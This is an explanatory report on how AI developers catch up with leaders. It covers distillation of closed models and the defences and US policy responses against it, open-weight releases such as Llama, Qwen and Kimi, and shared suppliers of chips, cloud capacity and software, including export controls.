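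The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, particularly for manufacturers. They don't instruct companies to distil American models.

### Detection and its mistakes

A distiller's requests can look harmless one at a time. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. If tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, the purpose becomes clear. Anthropic therefore uses software to detect repetitive requests that target a few valuable skills, and accounts that act together.

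Such software will also flag some honest customers. Suppose a company has 2 million ordinary accounts and 25,000 that belong to distillers. If its software flags 90 percent of the distillers' accounts and 1 percent of the ordinary ones, it will flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and 20,000 ordinary ones. Researchers who run benchmarks look especially suspicious, since a benchmark consists of many similar questions on a narrow subject.

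The harm from wrongly flagging a customer depends on how the company responds. It can ban the account, but Just Security reports that after Anthropic banned accounts in one network, others replaced them within hours. The three agencies recommended secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers, for example with shallower reasoning, because distillers who knew would move to another account. They also said companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know.

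Identity checks make it harder to open false accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but distillers have reached the model through resellers. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest students and small companies face these tighter checks too.

### Protecting hidden reasoning

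Anthropic encrypts Claude's full reasoning before sending it to a customer's software, to keep distillers from training on it. The software returns the encrypted reasoning with the next request so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Distillers had found ways to expose the reasoning by altering earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the remedy, which is to reject a request if the conversation before the reasoning has changed.

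Legitimate programs also alter conversations, for example to shorten them or change the model's tools. Their developers have to adapt the programs or let Anthropic remove the reasoning from those requests, and removing it can make Claude produce many more tokens. Anthropic began with accounts opened since 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse, and applied the rule to all developer accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can now use it. This makes transcripts from a banned account less useful to a distiller.

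Anthropic estimates that its defences cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, so smaller campaigns could still succeed in collecting some. If Alibaba's alleged campaign had been 99 percent smaller, it would still have collected 288,000 exchanges, nearly twice the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, though these would be less useful without the full reasoning.

A delay at Zhipu also gives some support to Anthropic's claim that the defences work. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation. That explanation comes from one anonymous source, however, and large models are often late for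 other reasons. Zhipu did release a less ambitious model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. New American limits on access to chips took effect on 19 November, so it will be hard to tell what caused any further delay.

### Cooperation between competitors

A distiller blocked by Anthropic can turn to OpenAI or Google, and no single company can see all of a campaign that uses several companies' models. Sharing signs of fraudulent accounts would help all three companies. They already share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

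Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that narrow exchanges of security information would probably be lawful, but that lawyers would have to examine each case, which is slow when distillers change their methods quickly. The article's author works for the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for clearer guidance. In 2014 the two agencies told companies that antitrust law should not stop them from sharing legitimate information about cyberattacks, and Congress turned that position into law the following year. An equivalent for distillation would need limits, since companies that discuss suspicious customers could also discuss prices or which customers to refuse.

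### Washington's response

Kratsios's office promised in a memorandum on 23 April 2026 to share intelligence with American developers, help them develop defences and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as defences improved, according to Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memorandum imposed no penalties. Lawfare called it "a little governmental fist-shaking" and doubted it would frighten Chinese developers.

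In June, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Several bills in Congress would give the government more specific tasks or powers.

| Bill | What it would do | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify distillers publicly and allow sanctions | House committee approved it 43–0 on 22 April |
| Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act | Try to stop foreign adversaries from extracting closed American models' key features | Referral to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August |
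| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance | Sponsors presented it in October |

The first bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which companies had distilled American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. Officials would then vote on adding those companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The president could also choose to freeze their property. Just Security considers that discretion useful, because the president could offer not to freeze a company's property if it stopped.

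Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored the second bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*. The third has bipartisan support in the House. One of its sponsors, Pat Harrigan, fears that China will stay six to 12 months behind at 5 to 10 percent of the cost and then leap ahead when American investment falters (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Distillation could help a Chinese developer stay close behind at low cost, but the developer would need its own chips and research to leap ahead.

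None of these bills is known to have become law by early December 2026, and the United States has not announced sanctions specifically for distillation. Zhou (2026) confirmed in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over the allegations. Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons. If the agencies are right about its use of GPT-5.5 and Claude, the listing didn't stop it from distilling American models.

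Another possibility is to treat covert distillation as theft of trade secrets. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that Congress add a provision to the first bill that does this. The provision would make it easier to use the law under which the United States sanctioned Linwei Ding's company in October. Without it, theft is difficult to argue, because a company may lawfully learn from a competitor's product, and customers are supposed to see a model's answers. The government would have a better case where a distiller used false accounts to extract reasoning that the developer had hidden.

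Sanctions on a few companies might also leave much of the benefit of distillation untouched. According to an analysis cited by Just Security, other Chinese developers pick up the extracted capabilities through published methods and open-weight models, without distilling any American model themselves.

American officials have raised the matter with China directly. On 24 April the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told its diplomats to warn other governments. In July, Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitment.

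### Ordinary research and legitimate users

Broad rules against distillation could restrict a lot of useful work. The Berkeley study of early imitation models, for example, relied on ChatGPT's answers, and startups and open-source projects routinely share models and training data. Critics see a double standard, because American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and are still fighting lawsuits over it.

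The House bill addresses part of this objection. It describes training that follows the model owner's terms as "a legitimate research method" and distinguishes it from the attacks the bill covers. The bill is also aimed at foreign "entities of concern" that extract capabilities from closed models, so it wouldn't target the Berkeley team. In his memorandum, Kratsios also recognises that distillation has legitimate uses, including in open-weight models. Under the AI Cyber Defense Act, the standards agency would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing.

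A narrow definition wouldn't protect everyone who does business with a sanctioned company. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers more carefully, and American firms that had built products on a Chinese open-weight model might not know whether they could keep using it. China's commerce ministry says nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the government not to cut off their access to such models. Just Security suggests giving companies time to adjust and licensing some continued use. This would reduce the disruption but also weaken the penalty.

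Legal exemptions can't stop technical defences from obstructing legitimate research. Detection software has access to an account's requests but not the purpose behind them, and developers who hide a model's reasoning from distillers also hide it from safety researchers. Developers could register trusted researchers in advance and give them fuller access, but they would then be choosing who gets to examine their models, and a distiller could try to pose as a trusted researcher.

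## Models released with open weights

A company that sells access to a model can ban suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning. It loses both options once anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all released the weights of models that cost millions of dollars to train.

### What a download provides

Another developer who has a model's weights can train it further without repeating the expensive initial stage. Some developers that keep their weights private let customers do this through their service, but the customers can't download the resulting model or choose the training method.

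A downloaded model can also serve as the teacher in distillation, and its developer cannot ban accounts or limit usage. It shows the full reasoning and the probabilities that a rival's service normally withholds. A student model that splits text into the same tokens can learn directly from those probabilities. The downloader must still pay for the chips that generate the answers.

The files also show the architecture, including the number of layers and experts. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, acknowledges that the expert layers of its Inkling model largely follow DeepSeek-V3. Each of these layers has 256 experts, six of which are used for any given token, plus two that are always active. DeepSeek had also described its design in a paper, so Thinking Machines may not have needed the weights for this. But engineers who have the weights can run the design and check that they have understood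 it.

### What a download leaves out

A finished model doesn't include the means of making the next one. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and its method of collecting data, but not the training data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. It also released a technical report, fast code for the attention layers, a library for communication between experts, and tools for running agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. NVIDIA lists the method of labelling Inkling's training data as undisclosed. If Moonshot stopped releasing models, its users could improve K3 but would have to build a successor with their own data and practice tasks.

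Compute is the other obstacle. The programmer Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of chip memory, so K3 fills most of it before serving any users. Training needs far more memory, because common methods store about 16 bytes per weight to keep track of recent adjustments as well as the weight itself. For K3's 2.8 trillion weights, that comes to 45 terabytes, or about 20 such servers. Some methods need less memory because they adjust only a small set of added weights, but they also limit how much the model can change.

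Large models therefore take longer to spread than small ones. In *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded days after Moonshot announced K3, Lambert estimated that outsiders might need an extra month before they could train and use K3 at scale. His guest, Florian Brand, expected hosting companies to be quicker because they now often get the weights in advance. Brand was right, as seven companies were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter when Moonshot released the weights, most at Moonshot's own prices.

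### From Llama to Kimi

Meta announced its Llama models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and Meta's takedown notices could not stop the copies from spreading. According to Meta, the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most tests. The largest version had taken 21 days to train on 2,048 chips. People who could not have afforded such a run now had a capable base model. Within about a week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. But Llama was not at the frontier, and OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak.

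Meta then began releasing weights on purpose, starting with Llama 2 in July 2023, which nearly all businesses could use for free. A year later, by Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 came within about ten weeks of the frontier. Meta reported a billion downloads of Llama models by March 2025, though such totals include repeated and automated downloads.

By then many developers preferred Alibaba's Qwen models, which came in a wide range of sizes. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. No other family of models had as many. Some derivatives are serious products and others are hobby projects, so the figure measures popularity better than usefulness. Researchers also rely on Qwen. According to Lambert, they have designed so many experiments around its small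 models that switching to another family takes time.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, gave outsiders a strong reasoning model whose reasoning they could read and train on, whereas earlier open-weight releases had mostly given them a model to build on. DeepSeek also released six smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had distilled from R1.

Other companies soon changed their policies. Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, announced in February 2025 that it would release the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models, and did so in June. Moonshot had kept Kimi k1.5 closed but released the weights of Kimi K2 in July. OpenAI followed in August with its first open-weight language models since 2019. R1's success probably encouraged these decisions, but the trend in China began earlier. Alibaba had been releasing weights since 2023, and MiniMax released a large open-weight model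 days before R1.

Moonshot brought open-weight models close to the frontier in 2026. It announced K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its weights on Hugging Face in early November. K3.1 Pro was then about two months behind the best public closed model.

| Release | Date | Main licence terms |
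|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023 | Approved researchers only, no commercial use |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Commercial use, except by companies with over 700 million monthly users; no training of rival models on its outputs |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | As before, but its outputs may train other models if their names begin with "Llama" |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | Free use, alteration and sale for most sizes (Apache 2.0) |
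| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Almost no restrictions (MIT), with distillation expressly allowed |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | As MIT, but products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display its name |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Companies that sell access to models and have over $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate agreement |

The terms became looser until R1, but Moonshot has since tightened its own. Brand saw the same tendency at MiniMax.

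### How Cursor built on Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. The company did not mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until users found references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called the omission "a miss", Dataconomy reports. Moonshot said in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that it was proud to provide the foundation and that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company.

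*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Chan, Shalaby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor chose the model it would train further. Cursor compared Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on programming knowledge, keeping track of edits to a file, and predicting Cursor's private code. The last test requires a model's probability for every token of the code, and the report gives no such result for GPT-5.4 or Claude. Cursor chose Kimi, which won only the knowledge test but also ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. GLM-5 was better than Kimi at agentic coding before Cursor's training, but Cursor ignored those scores because reinforcement learning would change that ability so much.

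Cursor then trained Kimi on a large collection of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. It tested each version of the model in a copy of its own product. These scores, in percent, all come from Cursor's set-up:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

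On CursorBench, Composer 2 closed 91 percent of the gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released the same month. Cursor wrote that test from its own engineers' work, and Composer 2's training tasks resembled it. Composer 2 improved less on public tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual it may have barely improved on Kimi K2.5, for which Moonshot reported a score of 73.0 in its own set-up. Still, Cursor got close to the frontier in one valuable skill within two months of K2.5's release, without doing the initial training of a large model itself.

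The saving in compute was more modest. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, wrote that Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model. A rough check is possible, because the initial training of a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active weights. Moonshot trained its predecessor, K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens and then continued with about 15 trillion more, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). That gives

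6 × (32 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (30.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 5.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

If Moonshot's compute was a quarter of the total, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Repeating Moonshot's work would then have raised Cursor's compute bill by a third. At the cost per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, Moonshot's share would have cost about $10 million. Cursor's saving was larger, because this estimate leaves out Moonshot's post-training, experiments, data and staff.

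Kimi's share of the training compute shrank as Cursor did more of its own training. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, but Cursor's *Composer* attributes 85 percent of the model's compute to Cursor's training, which leaves about 15 percent for Moonshot's. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a much larger successor that the company is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times the total compute. Starting from Kimi K2.5 would save only about 1.5 percent of that compute, which is little reason to accept another company's design.

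### What Inkling took from Kimi

Thinking Machines says it trained its first model, Inkling, from scratch on 45 trillion tokens and used answers from Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models only for the first step of post-training. That step took a small fraction of the compute, and most of the rest of post-training was reinforcement learning with more than 30 million attempts. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data from Kimi in Inkling's final training phase, which could make Kimi's contribution seem large.

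Inkling has 41 billion active weights, and by the same formula its initial training took about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly twice as many as Kimi K2.5's. Even so, the two models scored about the same on difficult academic questions, although Inkling was clearly better at working in a computer terminal. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 beat Inkling on most of the tests that Thinking Machines published. Thinking Machines had experienced founders, a proven design and free teacher models, but its first model didn't match the best open-weight ones. It did produce a respectable model in less than nine months, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

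### Why companies release weights

Some companies make their money from products that sell better when good models are free. Alibaba rents out computers, and Lambert thinks its small Qwen models succeed by bringing developers to its cloud. Thinking Machines released its Inkling model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Willison notes. The company charges for Tinker, a service for training models further, so it gains if people choose Inkling as their starting point. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument for Llama in 2024, writing that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models.

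Chinese developers also have trouble charging for access. Luong writes that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. Foreign customers may not want to send their data to servers in China, but they can download the weights and run them outside China. Releasing weights also helps a developer that has too few chips, because hosting companies can serve customers with theirs. Moonshot's service struggled to meet demand when K3 came out, and the company's new licence lets it ask the larger hosting companies for a share of their income.

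The Chinese government encourages openness too. Luong describes a policy of spreading AI through the economy while depending less on foreign technology, and Lambert reports that Xi Jinping committed to open source in a speech in July 2026. Official support makes it easier for a company to release weights, but companies such as DeepSeek were releasing them before that speech and had their own commercial reasons.

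### Why some stop

A company has more to lose from releasing weights as its models improve. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that, for safety reasons, Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without its weights. Safety may have been a reason, but by then Meta had also spent billions on staff and chips, and releasing the weights would have given its rivals the results. Meta had much less to lose by releasing Llama 4, which was well behind the frontier. Meta did release another open-weight model in October 2026, but Raschka ranked it below Amazon's Ergo, which was about six months behind the frontier.

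Alibaba has long given away its smaller models and sold access to its largest. It kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. In July 2026, Alibaba announced that its next big model would be open-weight, which Lambert called a big change. In November, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and had claimed that it rivalled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The launch looks more like a return to Alibaba's usual practice than a full retreat from open weights.

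Safety matters more for an open-weight model because the developer can't recall it or stop users from removing its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to limit the model's abilities by removing cyberattack material from its training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored only 33 percent, so the new one was still far more capable. Developers can weaken a model's hacking skills before release, but hacking draws on the same programming skill that customers want.

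### Whether open weights erode the leader's position

Open weights limit how far behind a competent follower can fall. Suppose the best open-weight model is three months behind the leader and a follower needs two months to adapt it. The follower will then launch at most about five months behind the leader, even if its own research achieves nothing. A follower that is already ahead of the open-weight model gains little from downloading it. If open-weight releases stop, the limit grows by a month every month for followers that depend on them.

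By the summer of 2026, the open-weights model Kimi K3 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as the best models from Google, xAI and Meta. Anyone with enough chips could therefore download and run a model roughly as good as the third-best company's. This let many more businesses offer a strong model, but it did not bring any of them level with Anthropic or OpenAI.

Open weights don't save the largest companies much computation either. Luong gives an estimate of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for xAI's Grok 4, about 85 times the figure calculated above for Kimi K2.5. A company on that scale might still learn from a rival's design or train its own model on the outputs of the rival's. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using open-weight models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to help train its next flagship. The leaders can do the same, so open weights probably have little effect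 on the gap between the richest companies.

American developers of open-weight models have not caught up with Moonshot and Zhipu, even though both companies' weights and answers are free to download. Lambert similarly argues that if distillation, or training on another model's answers, were enough, everyone could easily match GLM or Kimi. The gap suggests that owning a strong model is much easier than learning to make a better one, although the comparison isn't quite fair, since an American company could have matched K3 immediately by hosting it and chose to train its own model.

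The low prices of open models may hurt the leader more than the loss of technical secrets. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on Artificial Analysis' index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, according to Luong. If customers switch, the leader has less money for chips and research. Brand expects AI for ordinary work to become a cheap commodity while the most advanced models, such as those that make scientific discoveries, become harder to get. In that case the leader would lose income from routine tasks but could keep its lead in the most difficult ones.

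Open releases would give everyone a frontier model only if a company at the frontier released its weights, and such a company has the most to lose by doing so. The most likely exception is a company like Meta or Nvidia, which could reach the frontier while still earning most of its money from other businesses. Weights can also leak, as Llama's did. K3's files would fit on a single ordinary hard drive, as would those of a closed model of similar size. A leak would erase the leading company's advantage over anyone able to run the model, until the company finished its next one.

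## Shared suppliers of chips, cloud, software and data

Training a new model and running a downloaded one both take chips. Nearly all developers depend on the same few companies for them, and many also share suppliers of software and training data. Nvidia sells each new, faster chip to OpenAI, Meta and any other permitted customer with enough money, so none of them can keep the improvement to itself.

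In the earlier catch-up example, the leader gained 14 points a year from its own work and the follower gained 7, and the lead settled at three months. Suppose a new chip makes a developer's own work 25 percent faster. If only the leader has it, the leader's pace rises to 17.5 points and the lead grows to 3.6 months. If both can buy it, the follower's pace also rises, to 8.75 points, and the lead stays at three months. A common supplier therefore stops the leader from adding a better chip to its other advantages, but doesn't change any difference in their budgets. It also helps newcomers, who can buy in months what they would need many years to develop.

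### From lithography machines to data centres

AI chip production depends on ASML, the Dutch company that is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Its main customers are the chip makers TSMC, Samsung and Intel. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's AI chips and the ones Google and Amazon design for themselves. A better ASML machine or TSMC process therefore improves the chips of competing companies.

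AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

Nvidia designs the processors that most developers use. Its B200 and B300 chips each do the work of about 2.5 of its older H100s, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Customers also depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and may have to rewrite code if they switch to another maker's chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented.

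Much of the other software is free. PyTorch, which Meta's researchers created and a foundation has managed since 2022, calculates how to adjust a model's weights and helps split the work among many chips. Google offers a free alternative called JAX. When somebody contributes a faster routine to either library, every developer can download it, although large companies also write software they keep private.

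Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI measures a data centre by the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. These were some of the largest sites between March and May 2026, according to Epoch AI:

| Site | Owner | Capacity in H100s | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | Meta |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 560,000 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
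| Abilene | Oracle | 510,000 | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 450,000 | OpenAI, Microsoft |

The world's largest data centre has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record. A developer that buys the largest one can expect somebody else to have one twice as large in about that time.

### How xAI bought its way in

Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, started in March 2023 with almost nothing except money and experienced staff. It raised $22.13 billion and arranged a further $5 billion in debt, according to the private-company research firm Sacra. It brought its Colossus data centre in Memphis online in 122 days. By early September 2024, Colossus had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, more than any other single AI site that Epoch AI tracks. Google's largest site had 80,000 when Colossus overtook it, but Google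 had several other large sites, so xAI did not have more compute in total. By mid-February 2025, Colossus had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s.

By June 2025, xAI's Colossus contained more than $7 billion worth of hardware, making it the most expensive AI supercomputer in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. A month later, Grok 4 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a major index, just over two years after xAI was founded.

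xAI didn't stay there, and Grok 4.3 scored only 38 on a later version of the index. *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's two best models. But xAI was still five or six months behind on the ECI that month. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models and Google had the sixth.

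Chips alone evidently did not give xAI the best training methods. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, which would mean xAI used more compute than its rivals to get similar results. In May 2026, Musk assured investors that he was rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026).

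The purchases did not bring xAI enough customers either. Its chatbot, Grok, and Musk's social network, X, had 550 million monthly users between them, but only 117 million used Grok's AI features in March 2026, according to company figures in *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, began renting out the spare capacity. In May it agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month, and in June it made a deal with Google. Fortune (2026) calculates that the two contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025.

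Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, called the Anthropic deal "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model" (Morningstar, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). But Musk said that xAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, and Grok 4.6 came out three months later. By then SpaceX had also acquired Cursor (Hall, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*), so some of the improvement may have come from Cursor's staff and data. The acquisition was another purchase, but one that not every competitor could make.

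### Money and waiting lists

Shared suppliers put developers on an equal footing only if the developers can all pay. At the rate in Anthropic's contract, 100,000 chips would cost about $4.6 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026, according to a Brookings Institution researcher's testimony to a congressional committee (Chan, 2026). That averages more than $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of China's richest AI companies, planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year.

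A shared chip supplier can protect the leader's position while rivals wait for their orders. Suppose a chip maker can deliver 100,000 chips a month and the leader has ordered the next 600,000. A rival with just as much money would have to wait six months for its first chip.

In early 2026, Anthropic ran short of computing capacity and had to limit how much customers could use Claude. It had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The quickest remedy was to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center from a competitor whose owner, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic "evil" a few months earlier.

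Renting compute from a competitor is risky because the competitor can withdraw it. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). SpaceX took 91 days to bring Colossus 2 online, which was exceptionally fast, so Anthropic could hardly build a replacement in time. Musk also reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

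### Google's chips, exclusive deals and shareholdings

Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, for more than a decade. It doesn't have to pay Nvidia's profit margin on them, and it can design each generation for the models it plans to train. Better TPUs could therefore give Google an advantage that its rivals can't buy.

Google sells and buys compute. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, so one of Google's closest competitors benefits from its chip design. Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 until June 2029, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). The Next Web reports that this pays for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, and that Google described them as "bridge capacity" to meet demand from business customers. TPUs also depend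 on TSMC and on the same memory makers as Nvidia's chips, so designing its own processor frees Google from only one of its shared suppliers.

An exclusive contract can keep a supplier from serving rivals, but it can also limit the developer that signs it. Until January 2025, Microsoft had the exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, so OpenAI couldn't freely go elsewhere when it wanted more chips than Microsoft would provide. OpenAI has since signed large contracts with Oracle and other companies.

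Many suppliers also own shares in developers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Nvidia has stakes in several developers. When chips are scarce, a supplier might serve a developer it partly owns before others. But Google profits from Anthropic's success even as it competes with Anthropic, and Nvidia is better off with many strong customers than with one big enough to demand low prices or design its own chips. Nvidia has backed Reflection, a start-up that builds open-weight models and is renting Nvidia's GB300 chips in Colossus 2 for $150 million a month. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) notes that Reflection's competitors get compute from the same source.

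A company that wanted to stop sharing suppliers would have to make its own chips as well as design them. SpaceX has such a plan, called Terafab. Its *S-1/A*, a prospectus for investors, sets a long-term goal of a terawatt of computing hardware a year. That is a thousand times the power of both Colossus sites as the company described them in May 2026, so the goal doesn't show what SpaceX can do soon.

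### Export controls and ways around them

Governments can also decide who may buy. During President Trump's first term, the United States stopped China's Huawei from using TSMC and kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These controls affect Chinese developers much as if a new chip were sold only to the leader.

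At first, Chinese companies could legally get around the rules. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to stay within the 2022 limits, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The 2023 rules banned the H800 too. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, but new American limits on access to chips took effect in November 2026.

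Chips also reach China illegally. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country the year before, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Huawei may also have evaded the rules by getting TSMC-made parts through another company. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, in 2024 after a part matching one it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

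Chinese developers can also use chips that never enter China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15 percent, but notes that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because customers can rent many machines remotely. Chan lists smuggling, overseas compute, efficient models and distillation as likely reasons Chinese developers have stayed close despite the controls, though nobody has measured how much each contributed.

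### What Huawei can supply

Chinese companies are building their own supply chain. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips. In 2025, according to figures Chan cites, Chinese chips had 41 percent, and about half of those came from Huawei. Huawei sells to competing Chinese developers, so it could come to narrow the gaps between them, much as Nvidia does elsewhere, although its customers still have far less to buy than Nvidia's do.

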